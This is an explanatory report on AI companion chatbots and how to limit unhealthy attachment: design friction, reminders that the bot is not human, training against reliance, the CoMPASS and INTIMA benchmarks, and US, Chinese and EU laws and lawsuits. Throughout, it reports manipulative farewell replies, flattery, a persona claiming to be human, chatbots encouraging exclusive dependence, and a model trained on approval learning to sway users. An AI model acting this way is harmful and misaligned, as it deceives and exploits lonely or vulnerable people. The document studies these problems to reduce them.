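Deliberate friction makes a chatbot slightly harder to use. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes how researchers designed such friction for general assistants. They wanted it to turn users' attention to the task or their own reasoning, so they rejected random capital letters, shaking text and symbols in place of nouns, which only made replies hard to read.

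A companion chatbot might add useful friction by asking a user who wants a verdict on a quarrel to describe the other person's view first. This would address a weakness of sycophantic replies, which rarely mention the other person. But friction in every conversation could drive away more users than an occasional pop-up would, since they can switch to a competitor that doesn't add it.

Companies can also remove the manipulative replies that some companions send when people try to leave. Judging by the farewell experiments, a company that did this would lose at most three or four messages per goodbye.

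### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Some laws require chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't human, on the theory that this will make users less attached. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Many confide in a chatbot precisely because it won't judge them or gossip. Since confiding creates closeness, a reminder could even strengthen the bond.

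Reminders that a chatbot isn't human could also hurt users. A lonely person whose only source of support is the chatbot may feel more alone. In the most extreme case, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn, someone might want to die in order to join the chatbot in its own reality. They say a young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in a final message.

Their argument is most speculative about the danger of suicide, because that message doesn't show that a reminder played any role. Their claim that users already know they are talking to software is better supported, since the people Pang and colleagues interviewed did know. But some users aren't sure, like Thongbue Wongbandue, who kept asking Meta's "Big sis Billie" whether she was real.

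Tech Policy Press argues that companions should always answer truthfully when users ask whether they are talking to an AI, but suggests that lawmakers consider limiting unprompted periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may do the most harm in these conversations. A company could test this by randomly varying when reminders appear and asking users about their mood and loneliness some weeks later. Interrupting a romantic scene with a reminder also spoils part of what a companion app sells, whereas a line of small print costs the company almost nothing.

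### Routing to another model or a helpline

In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. By late October, the company had also expanded access to crisis lines. Reasoning models usually cost more to run and respond more slowly. Switching models can also change the chatbot's familiar tone when a user is most upset.

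OpenAI's published results don't separate the effect of routing from that of better training. Outsiders can't easily measure the effect of routing either, because they have no way to automate large-scale tests of it.

Another safeguard, which seems to have little effect on popularity, lets ChatGPT use short safety summaries of warning signs from earlier conversations. In OpenAI's internal tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, so the result may not apply to a similar safeguard against attachment.

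### Training against emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's default model to discourage users from depending on it at the expense of their relationships with other people. OpenAI worked with clinicians to describe good and bad replies. In one example, a user says they prefer talking to AI. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to what people offer rather than replace it, and asks why talking to it feels easier.

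OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

| Method | Earlier model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's rules |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesirable replies |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | Acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% |

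The automated test showed the largest improvement, with failures falling from 49.3% to 2.4%, a reduction of 95%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built this test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to score poorly. Clinicians found a much smaller improvement, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has admitted sometimes failed to recognise emotional dependency. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the new model's automated score of 97.6% partly reflects one grader's criteria for a good reply.

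OpenAI has continued this work. Its 2026 voice models scored 0.91 on emotional reliance in a test with artificial prompts, up from 0.72 for the previous models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. It also warns against comparing its scores with those in earlier reports, so the scores don't measure how much ChatGPT has improved since 2025.

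Such training can drive away the most attached users. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, found that some responded to GPT-5 by recreating their companions on other companies' chatbots. Others preferred the new model because it was less sycophantic. If the most attached users move to a less careful service, the training no longer protects them and the company loses their business.

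The closest outside test supports part of OpenAI's account. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns in which another model played a user with conspiratorial, delusional or pseudoscientific ideas. Two research assistants graded each reply. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once a turn. The test covered delusions and flattery rather than attachment, so it is only an indirect check of OpenAI's account.

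Kirgis and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier test of GPT-5 through the API. In August 2025, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour about ten to one. In early October the ratio was roughly reversed. OpenAI released its update on 3 October, which may explain the change. If so, an outside test detected the improvement, but the change also shows how quickly such results can go out of date.

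### Encouraging human contact and limiting romance

OpenAI's results cover only what the model wrote, so they don't show whether users contacted friends. Such contact may help, since first-year students became less lonely after two weeks of messaging another student. But advice to see friends is little use to someone who has none, and repeating it could feel like rejection. Helping a user write to a specific relative or find a local choir seems more promising. An ad-funded app shows fewer ads when a user spends the evening at choir practice, but a subscription service loses no revenue unless the user cancels.

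Limits on romantic personas would cost companion apps much more. De Freitas found about half of Replika's users had romantic relationships with their companions, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18, but its rule for adults targets dependence rather than romance.

For adults, the evidence supports narrow limits on romantic chatbots better than a ban. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots increased attachment but made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 distressed many existing users. A company could allow romance but prevent the chatbot from acting jealous, making users feel guilty or claiming to be human. This would be easier before launch than after people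 had fallen in love with the character.

### Testing whether a model encourages attachment

Researchers can test how much a model tends to encourage attachment by having another model pose as a user. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to play four characters, including a 22-year-old computer science student and a 58-year-old widower. Each character began with an ordinary message, such as a question about an upcoming exam.

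In some conversations, the simulated user gradually treated the chatbot as human, expressed affection for it or relied on it instead of other people. An affectionate user might start with warm thanks, then speak of a genuine connection and finally call the chatbot one of the most important relationships in their life. Other conversations combined all three kinds of pressure or, for comparison, used none. If the chatbot resisted, the user tried another approach. Conversations lasted up to 12 exchanges but could end early if the chatbot kept refusing or fully gave in.

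The researchers tested eight models, with five runs of each combination of character and pressure, for a total of 8 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 800 conversations. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the bond), with 1 as neutral. They looked for seven signals:

- accepting human qualities
- returning affection
- endorsing the chatbot as a substitute for people
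- taking over the user's decisions
- joining in repeated requests for reassurance
- raising emotional subjects unprompted
- inventing a lasting identity or shared history

The judges agreed too little on the last signal, so the researchers left it out of the totals. The table shows Claude's average scores across all conversations, with models ordered from least to most encouraging.

| Model | Human qualities | Attachment | Dependency | Overall |
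|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Grok, older fast version | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

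Even the highest overall score is close to neutral, partly because the averages include conversations without pressure. By the twelfth exchange under combined pressure, both Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 1.5, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. Grok 4.1 Fast told one user to "come to me first". Models from the same company had similar scores regardless of size, which suggests that a company's training choices matter more than model size. The researchers didn't test companion characters such as Ani.

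Nobody has checked the CoMPASS scores against human ratings. The two AI judges ranked the models in almost the same order (correlation 0.98), which makes it less likely that Claude models did well only because Claude was judging them.

The judges disagreed much more about the size of the differences, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. Claude gave 52% of replies a 0, while GPT-5.2 gave 9% a 0. The highest overall score was 7.1 times the lowest according to Claude, but 2.4 times according to GPT-5.2. A stricter judge can shrink this ratio without changing the order. For example, adding 0.5 to Claude's scores of 0.14 and 0.99 gives 0.64 and 1.49, which lowers the ratio to 2.3. The judges also reached different conclusions in 10 of 24 tests of whether one kind of pressure had raised the matching score.

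Human ratings would help, but human raters also disagree. In the Princeton-led study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two research assistants' scores had a correlation of only 0.41, and each assistant agreed more closely with the AI grader than with the other assistant.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a benchmark from the AI company Hugging Face, is a simpler test. It consists of 368 single messages based on Reddit posts about AI companionship, and one AI judge scores the replies. All four models tested encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist when a user treated it as a friend or lover, but among the least likely to set boundaries when a user described a vulnerability such as loneliness or grief. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used the same benchmark with three AI judges. All three judges gave different ratings in under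 2% of cases.

Single messages are easy to test but can't show whether a model gives in under pressure. INTIMA also treats follow-up questions as a possible way to keep users talking. OpenAI's example of a good reply could therefore lose marks for asking why talking to the model feels easier, although a counsellor might ask the same question.

### What a company would measure if wellbeing were the goal

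OpenAI says that it cares whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came to do, and that spending less time there is often a good sign. It also tracks whether they return each day, week or month. These measures work well for someone who wants to understand a lab result, but they are a poor guide to whether ChatGPT is helping someone who came for company, because that person has no task to finish and may return every day out of dependence.

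A better measure would be how people are doing weeks later. A company could randomly give users different versions of a chatbot, then ask about their loneliness, mood and sleep after a month or two. The three-week Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano is a useful model, but with about 78 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.45 SD. Detecting a difference nine times smaller, 0.05 SD, would take 81 times as many people, because the required sample grows with the square of the precision. That would be about 6,300 people per group, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users.

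A company could improve its average wellbeing score by losing unhappy users. Suppose 90 users rate their wellbeing at 6 out of 7 and 10 rate it at 2, for an average of 5.6. If those 10 leave, the average rises to 6 although nobody feels better. To prevent this, researchers would have to follow everyone who started, including those who quit.

The company could also measure how much time users spend with other people, using short diaries or occasional questions about whom they had seen that day. A chatbot could inflate the reported time by nagging users to report more contact, and a social media company might count comments on its own platform as time with friends. A miserable family dinner would also count the same as a good one if the company measured only hours, so the survey should ask whether users felt closer to anyone afterwards.

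Finally, the company could ask users whether they are content with how much they use the chatbot, and whether they would choose the same amount for next month. Users are more likely to approve just after a comforting chat, and a chatbot could influence their answers by telling them for weeks how much it helps them. Some people in the Replika trial credited the companion with social benefits that the trial's separate measure didn't detect. Asking again after users have gone a few weeks without the chatbot would give a more considered answer.

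All of these measures would become less trustworthy if a company trained its chatbot to score well on them. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model trained on approval learned to recognise the users it could sway. A model trained on wellbeing surveys might similarly learn to influence the answers. It would be safer for companies to use the surveys only to decide which version to release, and for independent researchers to choose the questions and keep the raw answers. According to JCOTS, commercial chatbots currently lack independent, verifiable safety testing.

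## Laws, regulators and lawsuits

Companies adopted most of the protections described so far voluntarily, and can drop them when competition gets tougher. A law can hold every company to the same standard, so that careful companies don't lose users to less careful competitors. According to JCOTS, US state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed laws by the end of July. China has national rules on human-like AI, and the EU's general AI law also covers chatbots.

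Some laws on companion chatbots require a feature, such as a crisis message. Others ban certain designs, bar minors from using the chatbots, or require companies to disclose information. Lawsuits mostly discourage harm by making it expensive for companies.

### Required notices and crisis messages

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. The table compares the requirements in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) with those in New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

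| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | For everyone, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours |
| Reminder to take a break | Known minors, every three hours | Not required |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | A published protocol, including referral to a crisis service | A protocol to detect them and refer the user to a crisis service |
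| Sexual content | Reasonable measures against explicit images for known minors, and against telling them to engage in explicit conduct | Not covered |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Most users will not see the three-hour reminders. Even at Character.AI's reported peak, the average user spent 93 minutes a day on the service. California's rule on sexual content doesn't mention romantic conversation, so the "romantic or sensual" chats with children that Meta's internal rules once allowed would not necessarily break it. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, TechNet and other industry groups opposed SB 300, a follow-up bill that also deals with sexual content for minors.

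California's extra duties apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. This discourages companies from checking ages, because a company that never checks has fewer obligations than one that does. It is unclear whether an estimate from age-prediction software would count as knowledge.

General assistants probably fall under California's companion chatbot law. It covers any chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship across conversations, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. OpenAI would probably struggle to claim that exemption, because ChatGPT remembers its users and some of them regard it as a partner. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California companion chatbot bill*, a law firm's summary, also warns that the law may reach chatbots not built for purely social use. Voice-controlled speakers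 are exempt only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response, so an assistant such as Alexa+ could lose its exemption as it becomes more personal.

New York's definition is narrower. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), a chatbot counts as a companion only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. Ani almost certainly qualifies as a companion. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT does not, and a company in doubt could stop its chatbot from asking unprompted questions about emotions to stay outside the definition.

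### Bans on manipulative design

A company could make a companion jealous, like Ani, and still comply with both state laws if it showed the notices and had a crisis protocol. China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to the chatbot's behaviour itself. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence, damage users' real relationships or emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm them.

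When a user asks to leave, the chatbot must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. Users must be able to exit by voice or keyword, so a typed goodbye probably counts as a request to leave. If so, the rule prohibits every manipulative reply in the farewell experiments, including the curiosity hook, which drew little backlash from users.

The Chinese rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction, according to Article 2 in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They exclude work assistants, customer service, education and question-answering. A general assistant therefore comes under the rules if it also offers companionship.

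Large companies responded by separating companionship from their general-purpose chatbots. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen withdrew the agents that users had created. Tencent's Yuanbao also suspended its agent features, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). But Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, as *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) describes. The rules thus led ByteDance to move its companion business out of its most popular chatbot rather than end it, though many users lost existing relationships with their agents.

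Fines under the Chinese rules are very small. The maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only when a violation endangers someone's life or health and has harmful consequences. A thousand people paying $30 for one month would cover it. Regulators can also halt new registrations or close a service, which is a much greater threat and probably explains why companies acted before the deadline.

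Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads the person to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Another ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities that come from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

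The requirement of significant harm makes these bans hard to apply to companions. A curiosity hook that keeps someone chatting for another minute is manipulative but does little damage by itself. A companion that talked a confused pensioner into cutting off his family would be a stronger case, though a regulator would still have to connect the harm to the design. The maximum penalty, 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, is far larger than China's. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, that would be about $14 billion.

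The AI Act also requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. A character that insists it is human, as Meta's "Big sis Billie" did, would be hard to reconcile with this duty. But a label at the start of the chat, which Billie's chat had, might satisfy it.

### Restricting who may use a companion

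China bars companies from offering minors a virtual partner or family member. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services. Companies must offer a minors' mode with time limits and let parents block particular characters and restrict spending.

The best-known US federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. That version would ban AI companions for under-18s and require age checks for chatbot users, including adults. Chatbots would have to state that they aren't human at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes. Companies could be fined up to $100,000 for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. The federal measures covered in JCOTS's August 2026 policy review were still proposals at the time.

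A White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. According to JCOTS, several states focused on minors partly for this reason, and ten states' new laws have specific provisions for them. A New York bill, described in the State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, would ban certain features for minors and had reached its third reading after several rounds of amendments.

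California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared it could amount to a total ban on minors using these products. His worry was reasonable, since no developer can guarantee that a language model will never write something harmful.

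### Making companies disclose what they know

In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry under its power to demand information from companies without accusing them of breaking the law. It sent orders to seven companies, counting Instagram separately from its parent, Meta. The FTC asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do with personal information from conversations.

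Those answers could show whether a company measures harm as carefully as return visits. The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings. Such studies can take years. The agency demanded information from social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

From July 2027, California will require companies to report their protocols for handling users' suicidal thoughts and how often they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. The reports cannot include anything else, not even the number of users. If one company reports 10,000 referrals and another 50,000, the second may have users in greater distress, better detection or more users. Late amendments replaced independent audits with this self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters after the changes, according to a California Legislature analysis.

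China collects more information from companies. They must submit a safety assessment to provincial regulators before launching a human-like service, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers users' ages, how long they spend on the service, and how it handles emergencies. Regulators review these assessments every year. Researchers would learn more if regulators also published the figures.

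### Is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

In the United States, someone injured by a defective product can sue its maker, often without having to prove that the maker was careless. The injured person can claim that a feasible, safer design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, or that the company failed to warn of a danger. In a chatbot, the defect might be the lack of an age check, or safeguards that weaken in long conversations.

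These rules developed mainly for physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend them to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia wasn't liable to two readers who became seriously ill after relying on it. The court did not consider the information in the book a product. A company can argue that a chatbot's replies are more like the book's contents than like a physical product.

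A second defence is that the US Constitution's First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Character.AI made this argument when Sewell Setzer's mother sued it, citing its users' right to receive speech as well as its own rights. Her lawyers replied that words a program generates by prediction don't express anyone's ideas.

In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' First Amendment rights, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Google remained a defendant because the family plausibly alleged that it had supplied a component of the app and knowingly helped Character.AI.

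The ruling encouraged other families to sue, but other courts don't have to follow it because it was a preliminary decision by a trial judge. Character.AI and Google settled this case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas in January 2026, without publishing the terms, before an appeals court could review the ruling.

Section 230, a US law, also usually protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies, and Character.AI didn't rely on it when it tried to have the Florida case dismissed. Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 showed that even a plaintiff who wins may have to share a failed company's assets with its other creditors. This was another reason why it mattered that Google was a defendant.

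Even a solvent company may pay too little to change its behaviour, because causation is hard to prove in suicide cases. Suppose, for illustration, that a death costs a company $20 million when it has to pay, but it pays in only one case in ten. Its expected cost per death is $2 million, so a $5 million safeguard that would prevent one death loses money. If the company paid every time, the safeguard would save it $15 million. A law that requires the safeguard avoids the problem because nobody has to prove what caused a particular death.

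### Government suits over safety claims

Families had brought five wrongful death suits against OpenAI by November 2025, and a suit filed in March 2026 alleges that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported. The states allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI calls its protections for young users "industry-leading" and says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

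A state that sues over misleading claims has an easier task than a bereaved family, because it can seek penalties for the deception without proving that it led to a particular death. These penalties can add up quickly. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury decided that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set penalties of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. In August a judge added $567 million for creating a public nuisance, according to *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). Those findings concerned Meta's social networks much more than its chatbots, and the suits against OpenAI are at an early stage.

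Regulators can also use privacy law. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had no valid legal basis for handling people's data, an inadequate privacy notice and no effective age checks. The authority didn't have to show that Replika made anyone lonelier or more dependent. But a fine of that size would hardly affect a large company, since Meta earns about as much in 15 minutes.

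### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta's largest settlement over harm to children contains almost nothing about chatbots. In August 2026, the company settled with a coalition of attorneys general over claims that Facebook and Instagram were addictive to minors, and a judge approved the agreement by the following day. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) later corrected the number of attorneys general from 51 to 52.

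Meta puts the settlement's total at about $18 billion over ten years. Around $5.3 billion of that is due only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar limits and make matching payments. The states use lower figures, such as the $17 billion in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Even the full $18 billion would average less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year.

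Under-18s will have a two-hour daily limit on Facebook and Instagram, a block from midnight to 6am and prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Meta doesn't mention AI characters or the Meta AI assistant in its list of measures. Better age detection might help keep minors away from the characters. But the time limit and night block don't apply to direct messages, so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family, and Meta doesn't explain whether a chat with its AI inside a messaging app counts as a direct message.

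New Mexico, which wasn't part of the agreement, won stronger limits in court. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that the state had secured a direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors, and that he had hoped the national settlement would include one. Meta plans to appeal, but unless it succeeds, the strongest legal limit on its companions applies only in New Mexico, which has about two million people.

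The settlement still allows claims against Meta from state investigations identified in a letter by Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. The letter isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether those investigations concern chatbots. But Weiser called AI chatbots "a comparable concern" on the day of the settlement, Whitford and Miller (2026) reported in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*.

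### Objections to these rules

Laws that limit what a chatbot may write could restrict the company's freedom to speak or the user's freedom to read. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check ages. An age limit on sexual role-play therefore looks easier to defend than one on friendly conversation. Courts also tend to accept laws that make businesses state plain facts, such as that a chatbot isn't human. JCOTS recommends that lawmakers regulate design features instead of content.

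A separate objection is that companies must check adults' ages to identify minors. The Center for Democracy and Technology criticised the Meta settlement for this reason, and because it limits every child's access regardless of individual needs. Rules that cover users of all ages avoid the first problem.

Xin Yanyan of Fudan University argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) that the main difference between the US and China is that US laws leave adults to decide and intervene only at extremes such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and regulates the relationship itself. The Chinese approach offers adults more protection against manipulation, but they may object that the government should not judge their relationships. "Excessively catering" to someone also has no obvious threshold, and a cautious company may remove a companion that a user values.

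Removing a companion does not relieve the user's loneliness. *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* (Zhang, 2026) argues that policymakers should look for ways to support people who seek comfort from AI. This is a strong argument for pairing restrictions with help, but it does not justify manipulative replies, which a company can remove while keeping the companion.

Vague legal duties are also expensive to follow. Dong and Wang (2026) found in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that China's rules define terms loosely and don't clearly divide responsibility between companies. They also argued that the rules identify vulnerable users too crudely and should take mental state into account. That would direct help to the people most at risk, but companies would have to infer more about their users' mental health.

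Large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily. If compliance cost $100,000 a year, it would take 28% of the average companion app's revenue of about $360,000, but a negligible share of OpenAI's. Rules could therefore leave the market to the companies with the most users. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting small companies from audits and paperwork. They have less reason to exempt small companies from crisis referrals, because a suicidal user is in just as much danger on a small app.

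The hardest objection to answer is that lawmakers are acting before they know what works. New York requires companies to remind all users that a chatbot isn't human, although researchers have warned that such reminders could be useless or even harmful. JCOTS accepts that the evidence is immature but argues that, with social media, voluntary commitments did little and a lack of public data delayed action. It recommends reviewing the effects of any law after it passes. A state could go further and let companies test different reminders on randomly chosen users if they publish the results.

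### Rules that affect revenue

Few of these rules address how companies make money from companion chatbots. An earlier draft of SB 243 came closest, with a clause on chatbots "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The enacted law omits this clause and doesn't mention subscriptions or advertising.

China's rules affect revenue by letting parents limit what minors spend and by requiring companies to get separate consent before they train models on sensitive personal information from conversations. In the EU, the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, which should prevent Meta from using a teenager's chats to choose ads on Instagram. General consumer law can also help subscribers. California, for example, requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions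 online to let customers cancel online.

No rule described here stops a company from showing ads beside an adult's conversation with a companion, or from choosing the version of a chatbot that brings the most people back. A general ban on encouraging engagement would be difficult to enforce, because people also use a chatbot more when it becomes more useful. Regulators could more easily ban particular tactics, such as a streak that resets after one missed evening or a message saying that the companion is lonely without the user.
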